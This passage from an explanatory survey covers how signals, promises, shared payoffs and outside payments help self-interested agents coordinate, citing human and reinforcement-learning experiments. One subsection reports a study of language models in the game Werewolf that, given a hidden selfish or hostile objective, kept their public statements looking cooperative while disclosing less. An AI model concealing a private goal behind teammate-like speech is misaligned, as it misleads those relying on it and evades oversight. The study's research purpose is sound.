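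If the informed agent's bias is b kilometres, the largest number of messages that can carry meaning is the largest n for which

2n(n − 1)b < 1.

A bias of 20 metres allows five messages, 100 metres allows two, and 250 metres or more leaves only babbling. Crawford cites an experiment by John Dickhaut and colleagues that gave some support to the general pattern, because messages became less informative as the players' preferences moved apart.

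### One message or two?

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, let people announce their intentions before playing a stag hunt like case A but with a private peak of 8. According to Crawford, pairs almost never both chose the shared option without messages, but did so 53 per cent of the time when one player could send a message and 90 per cent when both could.

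A single message reassures only the listener. The speaker still has to guess whether the listener believed it, and in this game, going to the shared site is worthwhile only if the speaker is at least 80 per cent sure. When both players send a message, each hears that the other intends to come.

Two-way messages are less useful when there are two shared goals and each agent prefers a different one. The standard example is a couple who want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. In experiments on this game, players coordinated 95 per cent of the time with one-way messages, 55 per cent with two-way messages and 41 per cent with none. When only one can speak, the pair nearly always goes where the speaker prefers. When both can speak, they may name different places and still not know where to meet. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two people who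 meet on a pavement and keep stepping to the same side. Adding two more rounds of two-way messages raised coordination only from 55 to 63 per cent.

Advice from outside can also help. In an experiment by John Van Huyck, Ann Gillette and Raymond Battalio, a non-binding public suggestion raised coordination from 40 to 98 per cent when it picked one of several equally good equilibria. Players followed it far less often when it favoured an inefficient or unfair one. Devetag and Ortmann report a later experiment in which recommending the risky option led players to the better equilibrium of a stag hunt. They also describe tests by Andreas Blume and Ortmann, in which larger groups played Van Huyck and colleagues' lowest-effort and median games. Simple announcements of intent quickly led these groups to the best outcome.

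### Testing Aumann's argument

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, compared a game like case A with one like case B. At the University of Manchester, 160 people played ten rounds, each time with a new partner. In half of the sessions, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose". The table shows payoffs divided by 100 and average payoffs calculated from the reported outcomes.

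| | Game like case A | Game like case B |
|---|---|---|
| R, S, T, P | 10, 0, 8, 8 | 10, 0, 9, 7 |
| Belief needed to go shared | 0.80 | 0.875 |
| Announcements of "shared" | 86% | 81% |
| Both went shared, without messages | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both went shared, with messages | 70% | 18.5% |
| Both went shared after both announced it | 93% | 25% |
| Average payoff, without messages | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Average payoff, with messages | 8.9 | 6.4 |

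People made the promise about equally often in both games, but in the second they usually broke it. Messages in that game left the average player slightly worse off, because they persuaded some people to go to the shared site, where many of them found nobody. The two players made different choices in 47 per cent of rounds with messages, compared with 27 per cent without.

These results fit Aumann's argument well, but the second game also has the higher threshold, which may explain part of the difference. Clark and colleagues found no significant difference between the games when nobody could talk. This is only weak evidence that the threshold mattered little, because almost every pair missed the shared peak in both games, leaving little room for a difference to appear.

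In a third game, players had nothing to gain by lying. Two players who both went to the shared site earned 10 each. A player who stayed private earned 9 if the partner also stayed private, but only 7 if the partner went to the shared site. Promises to go shared should be most believable in such a game, and when both players made them, both kept them 72 per cent of the time. But only about half of the announcements were for the shared option, and many players seem to have used their messages to secure the safe 9. Believable promises do little to bring players to the shared goal if they don't think the extra 1 is worth the risk.

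Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested both sides of the dispute with 252 people in Barcelona. One player in each pair could mark a written message. In the stag hunts, players earned 90 each if both chose the shared option and 70 each if both chose the private one. If they chose differently, the player who chose the private option earned 80 and the other earned 0, 10 or 50, depending on the version.

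| Condition | Players who chose shared | Pairs in which both did |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no message | 35% | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message before the sender's choice | 91% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, message after the sender's choice | 47% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before the sender's choice | 10% | 2% |

When senders sent their message before choosing, talk worked almost perfectly in games where, by Aumann's argument, it should have no effect. It worked much less well when senders wrote down their choice first, as Farrell had suggested. The payoffs were identical, and the receiver read the message before choosing in both cases. Charness suggests that the reversed order draws attention to the sender's motive for lying. The six groups in that condition also varied widely. Two nearly always chose the shared option, two soon gave it up, and two remained mixed.

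Charness concludes that the data from his experiment reject Aumann's conjecture when players send a message before choosing an action. Devetag and Ortmann count the same experiment as evidence for Aumann, which fits the results when players choose the action first.

The conflict with Clark and colleagues' results is harder to explain. Charness repeated their second game with one-way written messages. All 120 senders promised to go shared, and both players did so in 101 cases (84 per cent), compared with 18.5 per cent in Manchester. Charness mentions three possible reasons for the difference. Two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret than one, ink on paper may seem more sincere than a computer message, and students in Barcelona may have expected more of each other. If the third is right, whether a promise works in case B depends on the listener's experience of other people as well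 as on the payoffs.

### Promises in a prisoner's dilemma

In Charness's prisoner's dilemma, 71 messages (79 per cent) promised the shared choice, but the senders kept only 7 of these promises, and few receivers believed them. Since these senders broke most of their written promises, it is unlikely that people in the stag hunts kept theirs just because they had put them in writing.

Some people mind breaking a promise, which can change the game. Suppose breaking a promise feels like a loss of c to an agent in case C. After promising, it values T at 12 − c and P at 6 − c. If c is above 2, the game becomes a stag hunt, as it does with a dislike of taking advantage of a willing partner. When c is 3, the agent needs to be 75 per cent sure that its partner will go before it goes itself. When c is above 6, it goes whatever the partner does. The promise then works because the agent is disposed to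 be honest, and a purely self-interested agent lacks that disposition.

How agents communicate may affect how much they care about honesty. Charness cites work by Robyn Dawes and colleagues in which talking in person substantially increased contributions in a commons dilemma, where anonymous notes might have achieved little. A binding contract or a reputation could lead agents that don't care about honesty to keep their promises too, by giving them something to lose if they break one.

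### Do people believe words or actions?

An agent can look at what its partner did last time instead of listening to what the partner says. John Duffy and Nick Feltovich compared the two in a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma and a game of chicken. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* reports that messages were more effective when the payoffs gave players reason to believe them, and that seeing a partner's previous action was more effective when the payoffs did not. Bracht and Feltovich found something similar in a trust game, where an investor hands over money and an allocator decides how much to return. Letting the investor see the allocator's previous decision raised cooperation substantially, while a message from the allocator had little effect.

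Past actions are harder to fake than words because the agent has already received their payoffs. But an agent that pursued its private goal last round and has since changed its mind can only convey that in words.

Receivers who see both a sender's messages and its actions don't always do better. In a later experiment, reported in *Words, Deeds and Lies*, Duffy and Feltovich showed receivers a sender's current message and its previous action. Outcomes improved when the two pointed to the same choice and worsened when they conflicted. Some receivers could also see the sender's previous message, and so could tell whether it had lied. According to Devetag and Ortmann, people were fairly honest to begin with, and the chance of being caught lying raised coordination further.

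### Paying to be believed

A message can be more credible if sending it takes more resources than an impostor can spare. *Cheap Talk*, a chapter of *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, traces this idea to the economist Michael Spence and the biologist Amotz Zahavi. A classics degree from Harvard may teach nothing that an employer needs and still be good evidence of intelligence and enterprise. An antelope that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it is fast enough to escape.

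Two agents with the same abilities can use costly signals too, because honest and dishonest speakers expect different rewards. Suppose both would stay private if nobody said anything, and that one can pay k to announce that it is going to the shared site. If the announcement persuades its partner, an honest speaker ends with R − k and a liar with T − k. Silence would have given either of them P. The fee deters the liar but not the honest speaker if

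T − P < k < R − P.

In case A, any fee between 0 and 4 works. In case B, the fee must be between 2 and 4, since a liar gains 2 by luring its partner. In case C, a liar gains 6 and an honest speaker only 4, so any fee that stops the liar also stops the honest speaker. The condition can hold only if R is above T, so costly signals of this kind can help in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

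The speaker doesn't get the fee back, so with a fee of 3 in case B, the two agents together earn 17 at the shared site. That is less than the 20 they would have earned without the fee but more than the 12 they would earn at their private sites. Paying is also risky, because the speaker ends with 7 if its partner comes and −3 if it doesn't. It should pay only if it is at least 90 per cent sure that the announcement will work, and agents that confident have the least need for a signal.

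Experimenters have found that payments can help larger groups. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil auctioned the right to play their median-effort game. Anyone who paid a high price would lose money at the poorer equilibria, so each buyer could infer from the price that the others expected a better one. Groups moved towards the best equilibrium only when the auction was held. The auction may also have selected the most optimistic players, which would have improved the results even if nobody inferred anything from the price.

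Gérard Cachon and Colin Camerer charged players a fixed fee instead and got a similar improvement when everyone knew that the others faced the fee too. When players knew only about their own fee, the group's median choice didn't change. This suggests that the fee worked by changing what players expected of each other, rather than simply by making each player keen to recover the money, which a private fee should also have done.

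An agent can also go first and accept a loss. In an experiment by Kenneth Clark and Martin Sefton, 60 per cent of people chose the shared option in the first round when they knew they would keep the same partner, compared with 30 per cent when partners changed. An agent in case A that goes to the shared site alone loses 6 in that round. If this persuades its partner to join it from then on, the agent gains 4 in every later round, which more than makes up for the loss after two rounds.

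### Learning to announce a goal

Learning agents have an extra problem. Their messages have no meaning at the start of training, so they have to develop a language while they learn what to do. In 2018 Kris Cao and colleagues trained pairs of agents to negotiate how to divide some items. Self-interested agents made no effective use of a cheap-talk channel, while prosocial agents, which were rewarded for the pair's joint result, learned to exchange useful messages. This is roughly what we would expect from Crawford and Sobel's result, since two agents dividing a fixed set of items have a lot to hide from each other.

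Self-interested agents can learn to talk when their interests are closer. In *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments*, Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues (2022) trained two agents that set their own goals. The agents moved around a room with six landmarks. Each of the six individual goals required either agent to reach one landmark, and each of the 15 cooperative goals required the agents to cover two landmarks between them. The reward for a cooperative goal was twice the reward for an individual one. An agent received a reward only for the goal it had chosen.

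If both agents choose at random from the 21 goals, they choose the same cooperative goal in only about 3 per cent of episodes. Some other combinations also work, but in many the agents can't both succeed, however well they act. The agents therefore get little practice at cooperating.

The remedy was a short exchange before each episode, which Nisioti and colleagues call the Goal-coordination game. One agent, chosen at random, leads. It picks a goal and sends one of 30 symbols, and the follower then picks its own goal. Each agent keeps a table of the average reward it has earned from each combination of goal and symbol. The leader uses its table to choose a symbol for its goal, and the follower uses its own table to choose a goal for the symbol it receives. Neither sees the other's table, goal or reward.

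The tables start at zero, and in one run they were almost identical by the middle of training. In tests, both agents received the same goal, so the scores below measure how well they had learned to carry out goals.

| How the agents chose goals in training | Average reward in tests |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.828 |
| Given the same goal in half of the episodes | 0.913 |
| Goal-coordination game | 0.914 |
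| Given the same goal in every episode | 0.917 |

With messages, agents pursuing their own rewards did practically as well as agents whose goals came from a central controller. Agents that chose their goals independently and could see both goals only afterwards learned to recognise hopeless combinations, but scored about as low as agents that saw only their own goal. Messages helped because they arrived while the follower could still change its goal.

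The follower didn't always adopt the leader's goal. When the reward for cooperative goals was four times that for individual ones, a leader sometimes announced an individual goal and the follower chose a cooperative goal that included the same landmark. Nisioti and colleagues compare this to hearing that a housemate is buying pasta and deciding to buy the sauce. The follower received the larger reward, and the leader lost nothing.

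This setting favours cheap talk because neither agent could gain by misleading the other, much as in case A, and a designer had already given cooperative goals higher rewards. The experiment shows that agents can invent a way to announce their goals when they have no reason to lie. It doesn't test what they would do with the payoffs of case B or C.

### When a language model's goal changes but its speech doesn't

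Language models start with a shared language, but they can also use it to hide a private goal. *Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues, 2026) studies this in Werewolf, a party game in which most players don't know who is on their side. Two werewolves secretly kill a player each night, and by day everyone discusses who the werewolves are and votes to expel someone. The other six players form the village team. One of them, the seer, can learn one player's role each night, and another, the doctor, can protect one player from attack.

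All eight players were copies of the same model. In some games, the researchers gave one player a different objective but left its role unchanged. An individualistic player's only objective was to survive, and a malevolent player's was for the opposing team to win. The researchers ran 30 games for each combination of role and objective with each of four models: Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 mini.

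The village won about 71 per cent of games when everyone kept their original objective. Making one villager, seer or doctor individualistic lowered this by about 14 percentage points on average, although few of the comparisons were statistically significant. The drop was largest with an individualistic doctor. Qwen's doctors protected themselves 6 per cent of the time when they played for the team and 38 per cent when they played for themselves, and Gemma's did so 15 and 70 per cent of the time. Individualistic players survived no more often than those who played for the team.

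To see where the change showed, Fauchard and colleagues converted the agents' reasoning and public statements into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The reasoning fell into separate groups according to the agent's objective, but the public statements overlapped almost completely across objectives. Other players rarely noticed anything wrong, even when the researchers periodically asked them whether someone might be pursuing a different objective.

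The contrast may be less sharp than it looks, because an agent told to survive at all costs is likely to repeat that aim in its reasoning, and this alone could separate the groups. The agents' speech did change in how much it revealed. Across the four models, seers playing for the team revealed their role or what they had learned in 53 per cent of their statements, while individualistic seers did so in 37 per cent. For doctors, the share of statements that revealed their role or whom they had protected fell from 44 to 34 per cent. An agent with a private goal can thus keep talking like a teammate while telling the team less. Its partners would have to notice what it left out, which is difficult in a game where honest players also have good reasons to keep quiet.

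## How large must an incentive be to align the goals?

A promise to go to the shared site fails in case C because an agent earns 12 by breaking it and only 10 by keeping it. Only a change in the payoffs can close that gap of 2. The size of the change needed depends on who funds it and how much the agents trust each other. A small incentive can be enough for an agent that is sure its partner will come, but an agent that is unsure needs a larger one.

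### A stake in the group's total

A designer can give every agent a stake in the group's total payoff. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) do this by adding α times that total to each agent's own payoff. A game's selfishness level is the smallest α at which a collective optimum becomes an equilibrium.

In case C, an agent that leaves the shared site while its partner stays there gains 2, but the total falls from 20 to 12. A stake of α in the total offsets this gain if 8α is at least 2, so the selfishness level is 0.25. At that level, an agent values meeting its partner at 10 + 5 = 15 and leaving at 12 + 3 = 15. In the other four cases, the level is 0 because the collective optimum is already an equilibrium.

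The stake doesn't require money from outside. With α at 0.25, the two agents value a total of 20 as if it were 30. Dividing both agents' valuations by 1.5 brings the total back to 20 without changing how either agent ranks the outcomes. Each then receives five-sixths of its own payoff and one-sixth of its partner's.

The selfishness level and the price of stability measure different things. If P in case C falls from 6 to 2, the only equilibrium becomes much worse and the price of stability rises from 1.67 to 5. The selfishness level stays at 0.25, because an agent that leaves the shared site still gains 2 and lowers the total by 8.

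In some games the selfishness level is infinite. Suppose two agents each take a fraction of a common resource, and each unit they take is worth 1 minus the total fraction taken. The group does best when they together take half. If each takes a quarter and one of them then takes 0.01 more, that agent gains 0.0024 and the group loses 0.0001, so the gain is 24 times the loss. If the agent takes only 0.001 more, the gain is 249 times the loss. The ratio grows without limit as the excess shrinks, so no finite stake can deter every small excess.

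A stake can still help a great deal in such a game. Without one, the two agents together take two-thirds of the resource. When α is 1, they take four-sevenths, which recovers about 82 per cent of the group's loss from selfish behaviour.

### Handing over part of each payoff

Willis and colleagues proposed that agents transfer some of what they actually earn. Each agent keeps a share w of its own payoff and divides the rest equally among the others. Willis and colleagues define the self-interest level as the largest w at which the shared choice is an agent's best reply whatever the others do. This standard is stricter than Apt and Schäfer's, which requires only an equilibrium.

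If an agent and its partner in case C both go to the shared site, each earns 10 and the exchange makes no difference. If the agent stays private while its partner goes, it keeps 12w and receives nothing, because its partner has earned nothing. Going is therefore at least as good for the agent when w is at most five-sixths (about 0.83), the same threshold as before.

If the partner stays private, the agent gets 6 by staying private too. If the agent goes to the shared site alone, it earns nothing itself but receives a share 1 − w of its partner's 12. That share is at least 6 only if w is 0.5 or less, so the self-interest level is 0.5.

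Between these two values, a smaller transfer works only if the agents trust each other more. An agent that keeps five-sixths of its payoff must be certain that its partner will come. One that keeps two-thirds needs to be 50 per cent sure, and one that keeps half doesn't need to trust its partner.

### Larger groups

Willis and colleagues calculated the self-interest level for groups in which an agent gives up 1 by cooperating and provides others with benefits worth 3 in total. A pair can keep 75 per cent of their payoffs. If the benefits are split equally among the other members, a group of ten can keep only 25 per cent and a group of 100 only about 3 per cent, because each member gets so little of the benefit that it can offer the cooperator little in return.

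Targeting rewards helps if each agent depends on only a few others. In a ring where cooperation benefits only the next agent, ten agents that share equally can again keep 25 per cent, because most of what each one gives goes to agents whose choices don't affect it. If each gives only to the agent whose cooperation it needs, each can keep 75 per cent, however large the ring. When cooperation benefits everyone but near neighbours most, the share agents can keep never falls below about 43 per cent. Targeting doesn't raise that share when one central agent plays separately with each of the others, since the central agent has to reward them all.

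The selfishness level and the kept share can give different impressions of how group size matters. The table shows both measures for two games that Apt and Schäfer analyse, with the kept shares calculated from Willis and colleagues' definition.

| Game | Agents | Selfishness level | Largest kept share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping takes 1 from the helper and gives 2 to every other agent | 2 | 1 | 67% |
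| The same game | 10 | 0.06 | 67% |
| A common fund grows by a factor of 1.6 and all agents split it equally | 4 | 1 | 40% |
| The same game | 40 | 1.6 | 4% |

Apt and Schäfer conclude that the conflict in the helping game becomes less acute as the group grows. Each agent needs a smaller stake, but in a larger total, and still has to give up a third of its own payoff. In the common fund, a larger group splits the same benefit among more agents, and the problem is harder by both measures. The fund with four agents has the same payoffs as a typical public goods experiment, so participants in such an experiment would have to hand over 60 per cent of their earnings before contributing was in their own interest.

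The method does not account for fairness. If one agent's payoffs are three times the other's, the transfers that align them may leave both with equal amounts, and the richer agent might reasonably refuse the transfers.

### Sharing in games that take time

A formula for the self-interest level is rarely available for tasks that take thousands of steps, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) estimated it by experiment in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. They trained independent learners on their own rewards until the learners settled into selfish habits. Then they gradually lowered the share of its own reward that each learner kept, and looked for the largest share at which the group's total reward was not significantly below the best they had measured.

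Seven agents played Commons Harvest, a game in which they share an orchard and apples never grow back in an empty patch. The group's reward averaged 295 when each agent kept 33 per cent of its own reward and 540 when each kept 29 per cent, so the self-interest level lies between those shares. In the river-cleaning game Clean Up, also with seven agents, it lies between 25 and 29 per cent. An equal split among seven would leave each agent with 14 per cent of its own reward, and the agents could keep about twice that much and still cooperate.

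After learning to share in Clean Up, one agent became a full-time cleaner. It picked no apples, and its reward came from its share of what the others picked.

The estimates are rough because each comes from five training runs. In Clean Up, the average total was 4,173 when agents kept 29 per cent and 4,613 when they kept 25 per cent. This difference was significant at the researchers' threshold of 0.1 but would not have been at the more usual 0.05, which would have made the estimate higher.

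The incentive learners need also depends on where they start. Agents that had first learned each game alone had no selfish habits towards others. They reached cooperation even when they kept slightly more of their own reward than the estimated level, though more slowly. The published levels are therefore a better guide for reforming a selfish group than for starting a new one.

In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, sharing rewards did not help the five agents. Some mushrooms rewarded only the eater and others rewarded everyone. Eating a mushroom made more of the same kind grow, so even a selfish agent would eventually have earned more by eating those that rewarded everyone. Learners missed this delayed benefit unless they began in smaller groups, and a larger incentive could not give them the foresight they lacked.

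Sharing did not solve every problem in Commons Harvest either. Even when each of the seven agents in effect received an equal part of the total, so that their interests were the same, they got in each other's way and together earned less than a single agent did with the orchard to itself. Everyone would have gained if six had waited in a corner while one picked apples.

### Why pooling does not end a coordination problem

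In Case A, agents with identical interests can still miss the shared goal. If the two agents pool their payoffs and split them equally, they get 3 each when only one goes to the shared site. The threshold therefore falls from 0.6 to 3/(3 + 7), or 0.3, as it does for agents that care only about the pair's average.

The shared choice is now risk dominant. At the error rates assumed earlier, the agents spend about 98 per cent of their time together at the shared site, up from 12 per cent. But if each expects the other to stay private, both still stay private, because moving to the shared site alone reduces the total they divide. Handing over more than half lowers the threshold further, to 0.6w, but it reaches zero only when each agent gives away everything it earns and receives only the other's payoff.

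Pooling can also leave agents unsure who should do what. Willis and colleagues describe a game in which three agents earn the most in total if exactly two of them cooperate. If each keeps 60 per cent of its payoff, all three ways of choosing the two cooperators become equilibria, but the agents have no basis for choosing among them. If they agree in advance on who will stand aside, a different set of transfers can make each agent's agreed role its best choice whatever the others do, but the agents can then keep only 27 per cent of their payoffs.

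In case D, where staying private is best for the pair, pooling does harm. Two agents at the shared site get 10 each, but with pooling they get only 6 each if one leaves. Meeting at the shared site therefore becomes an equilibrium, and agents who start there could be stuck with a total of 20 when they could have had 24. Handing over more than a sixth of each payoff is enough to create this equilibrium.

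### A promise from outside

An outsider can remove the remaining doubt in case A by promising to pay 6 to any agent that goes to the shared site and finds nobody there. With this insurance, an agent that goes alone gets 6, as much as it would have earned at its private site, and it gets 10 if its partner comes. Going is never worse than staying and may be better, so both agents go and the outsider pays nothing.

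Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, worked out what such promises cost an outsider who can't change the rules, fine anyone or forbid any choice, but can promise payments that depend on what the agents do. They assumed only that agents avoid an option when another is never worse and sometimes better. They proved that the least the outsider must actually pay is the sum of what each agent could gain by being the only one to deviate from the desired outcome. The outsider can therefore bring about an outcome without paying anything if and only if it is already an equilibrium.

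In case C, each agent could gain 2 by leaving the shared site, so the outsider has to pay 4 in total. It can promise 2 to each agent if both come and slightly more than 6 to an agent that comes alone. Paying only an agent that comes alone wouldn't be enough, because an agent whose partner is at the shared site still earns 12 by staying away. The payment of 4 raises the pair's own total by 8.

The employer in case D, who wants both agents on one project, would also have to pay 4.

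The table applies these measures to all five cases. The aim is the collective optimum, in which both agents keep private goals in case D and adopt shared goals in the other four.

| Case | Selfishness level | Largest kept share, optimum is an equilibrium | Largest kept share, best whatever the other does | Outsider's payment | Belief needed to go shared after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
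| B | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Agents may miss the optimum even when the selfishness level is 0, as in case A, where they may well both stay private. Sharing payoffs works well in case C but can't fully remove the doubt in case A unless the agents give everything away, while insurance removes that doubt without their giving up anything. In case E, the agents are indifferent about helping when they exchange nothing, but handing over even 1 per cent makes helping strictly better.

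Insurance looks especially useful for large groups. With the payoffs of case A, if ten agents must all join, each needs every other agent to be 94.5 per cent reliable. Promising 6 to everyone who takes part in a failed attempt removes that requirement. But the agents then have to trust the insurer to pay, and it would owe nine of them 54 in total if the tenth stayed away by mistake.

A promise can also settle who does what. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's example, two agents choose between a fast service and a slow one. An agent gets 6 if it has the fast service to itself and 4 if it has the slow one to itself, but sharing a service halves these payoffs. The outsider promises the first agent 10 if both choose the fast service, and the second agent 10 if both choose the slow one. The first agent then does best to choose the fast service whatever the second does, and the second does best to choose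 the slow one. They therefore choose different services, and the outsider pays nothing.

All this requires the outsider to observe enough of the situation. In another of Monderer and Tennenholtz's examples, only the agent knows which of two situations it is in. To get the right choice in both, the outsider must pay at least 7 more for one action than for the other in the first situation, and at least 1 less for it in the second. An outsider that can't tell the situations apart can't do both, however much it is willing to spend.

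### Charging agents for their effect on others

A designer with the power to tax can charge each agent for the harm it does to the others. In a Vickrey–Clarke auction, for example, each bidder pays the loss that their presence causes the other bidders. Suppose one bidder values a painting at 10 and another values it at 7. The first wins and pays 7, because the second would otherwise have won a painting worth 7 to them. Each bidder does best by reporting their true valuation, whatever the others do.

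In case C, the designer can tax an agent that stays private by the amount its partner loses as a result. A partner at the shared site earns 0 instead of 10, so the tax is 10 and leaves the agent with 2. A partner that also stays private earns 6 instead of 12, so the tax is 6 and leaves the agent with 0, the same as it would have earned by going to the shared site alone. Going shared is therefore never worse than staying private, and neither agent pays tax when both go. The tax of 10 is much more than the 2 needed to offset the temptation because it matches the partner's loss rather than the agent's gain.

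With this tax, an agent's choice changes its own payoff by as much as it changes the group's total. When two agents pool their payoffs, each gets half of that change. The tax therefore produces the same threshold in case A as pooling does. An agent gains 14 by going if its partner comes and loses 6 if its partner doesn't, so it still needs to be 30 per cent sure that its partner will come.

Machine-learning researchers can apply the same principle in training by using a difference reward. Each learner receives the group's total minus what the group would have earned if that learner had taken a default action. If the default is the private site, a learner in case C receives 8 for choosing the shared site when its partner is there and 0 when its partner isn't. In case A, it receives 14 or −6. Choosing the private site always earns 0.

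A difference reward ranks a learner's options as the group's total does, but it is easier to learn from. In a group of 100, the total also depends on the choices of 99 others, so a learner can hardly see its own effect. Willis and colleagues mention that learners rewarded for the team's total can become "lazy" for this reason. But to use a difference reward, the designer has to calculate what would have happened if the learner had acted differently, which is much easier in a simulation than in a company.

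### Teams that divide what they produce

Pooling payoffs requires agents to share their burdens as well as their earnings. A team can easily divide its revenue, but its members can't transfer their tiredness to one another, and often nobody can see how hard each of them worked. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies the free riding that results. If a team can observe only its total output and must always divide exactly that output among its members, no way of dividing it makes the best level of effort an equilibrium.

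Border (2004) explains the proof in *Moral hazard in teams*. At the best level of effort, a member who slacks slightly saves effort worth about as much to them as the output lost. To deter this, the team must cut that member's pay by about as much as output falls. Since nobody knows who slacked, everyone's pay has to fall by that amount. If output falls by 1 in a team of ten, pay must fall by 10 in total, but a team that divides exactly what it produces has only 1 less to pay out.

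Suppose output is the sum of two members' efforts, and an effort of a costs a member a²/2. The surplus after costs is largest, at 1, when each member puts in an effort of 1. If the members split output equally, each receives only half of what an extra unit of effort produces, so each puts in an effort of 1/2 and the surplus is 0.75. With ten members, an equal split gives a surplus of 0.95, while the largest possible is 5.

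The team can solve this problem if it is willing to pay out less than it produces. Suppose each of the two members receives 0.9 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. If one puts in an effort of 1, the other earns 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 by matching that effort and nothing by slacking, so both working is now an equilibrium.

Both members doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because if one does nothing, the other would need an effort of 2, at a cost of 2, to reach the target. The bonus removes the temptation to free-ride but creates a stag hunt. A member choosing between an effort of 1 and none should work only if at least 56 per cent sure that the other will.

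Someone also has to withhold the output when the team misses its target, even though the members would prefer to divide it. Holmstrom thought an outside principal could do this, and suggested that firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers therefore have an advantage over partnerships.

The result depends on how members feel about risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that withholding output doesn't always produce the best effort when members dislike risk, but that such a team can sometimes get the best effort while paying out all its output. What Rasmusen calls a "massacre" contract punishes every member but one when output is low.

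### Who shares first?

Agents that would all gain from sharing their payoffs may still not want to be the first to do so. Suppose each agent in case C can commit to giving half of its payoff to the other. If both commit, they can meet at the shared site and get 10 each. If neither does, they stay private and get 6 each. If only one commits, both agents still earn more by staying private, where each earns 6. The agent that committed then gives 3 to its partner, so it ends with 3 and its partner ends with 9.

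Sharing solves the prisoner's dilemma over where to go, but it leaves the agents with a coordination problem, a stag hunt, over whether to share. An agent gains 1 by sharing if its partner also shares and loses 3 if its partner doesn't, so it needs to be 75 per cent sure of its partner before sharing.

*The Sharer's Dilemma in Collective Adaptive Systems of Self-Interested Agents* (Belzner, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the benefits of sharing with a coin worth 2 to a blue agent and 1 to a yellow one. If both reach for it, each has an even chance, so blue expects 1 and yellow expects 0.5. If yellow holds back and blue pays it 1 afterwards, each gets 1. Blue is no worse off, and yellow gains as long as blue pays.

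Belzner and colleagues then simulated markets with 10, 50 and 100 producers. Each producer chose how much to make, and some could also give part of their income to the rest. The group's total income rose with the number of producers that could share, but those that didn't share earned more than those that did. This doesn't show that sharers earned less than they would have if nobody had shared.

The simulation is weaker evidence that self-interested agents will choose to share. If everyone else's behaviour stays fixed, a producer always earns more by giving nothing. The learning method kept each producer's offers varying at random and did not allow negative offers, so the average offer couldn't fall to zero. Some of the sharing may therefore have come from this random variation.

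A contract that takes effect only when both agents sign removes the risk of sharing alone. In case C, signing then earns an agent 10 if the other signs and 6 if it doesn't, while refusing earns 6 either way. But an agent that expects its partner to go to the shared site even without a contract should refuse, because it can earn 12 by staying private. Willis and colleagues make the same point about the game of chicken, where an agent that already expects cooperation has no reason to pay for it.

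## Which incentive and enforcement schemes work when tested?

An incentive of the right size works only if somebody provides it and the agents understand how it changes their choices. Researchers have tested this with learning algorithms and language models. In some experiments the agents change each other's payoffs, and in others a designer sets the rewards in advance.

### Agents that pay each other

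Letting a learning agent reward its partner by adding "give a reward" to its list of actions tends to fail. The giver loses something immediately, while the partner changes its behaviour only after many learning updates. An ordinary learner credits an action with the rewards that follow in the same episode, so it accounts for the loss but not the later benefit.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, solved this by giving each agent two separate parts. One is an ordinary policy, which maximises the agent's own reward plus whatever the others pay it. The other is an incentive function, which takes the others' actions as input and sets a payment for each of them. Training repeats four steps:

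1. The agents play an episode and receive their rewards and payments.
2. Each agent updates its policy.
3. The agents play again with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to increase its own reward in the second episode, minus a charge for what it paid in the first.

For the last step, the agent multiplies two effects:

effect of a payment on the giver's reward = (effect of the payment on the partner's policy) × (effect of the partner's policy on the giver's reward).

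The giver therefore has to know or estimate how its partner learns. The method also worked when agents estimated each other's policies from behaviour, but they learned more slowly.

In the two-player game Escape Room, one agent must pull a lever, losing 1 point, so that the other can leave through a door and gain 10. Ordinary learners failed to escape. Learners with a "give a reward" action succeeded in some of the 20 runs and failed in others. Agents with incentive functions consistently came close to the best possible total of 9, because one learned to reward the other for pulling the lever. In the river-cleaning game Cleanup, one agent picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the other for cleaning. Their total approached that of agents trained centrally on the joint reward.

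A paying agent can also take most of the gains for itself. When Yang and colleagues paired one with an ordinary learner in a prisoner's dilemma, it paid the learner to cooperate while it defected. Two cooperators get −1 each, two defectors get −2 each, and a lone defector gets 0 while its partner gets −3. A payment of just over 1 is therefore enough to make the learner cooperate with a defector. If the payer bears the full cost, it ends with about −1 and the learner with about −2, which is hardly better for the learner than mutual defection. The same strategy would gain nothing in case C, where the necessary payment of 6 equals the difference between 12 and 6. The learners in these experiments could not refuse a payment, and Yang and colleagues leave open how to prevent this misuse.

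Gifts can be enough to get selfish agents to cooperate in a stag hunt. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) let selfish learners give each other part of their own reward. The learners exchanged gifts early in training, which made hunting the stag less risky, and they were then more likely to settle on hunting it together.

In case A, such a gift only has to exceed 1 to make the shared choice risk dominant. If an agent at its private site gives g to a partner that went to the shared site alone, S rises from 0 to g and T falls from 6 to 6 − g, so the belief needed to go shared falls from 0.6 to (6 − g)/10. The gifts can stop once both agents go shared, because neither then gains by leaving. But in case C, the temptation of 2 would return as soon as the payments stopped.

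### Payments that adjust to changing rewards

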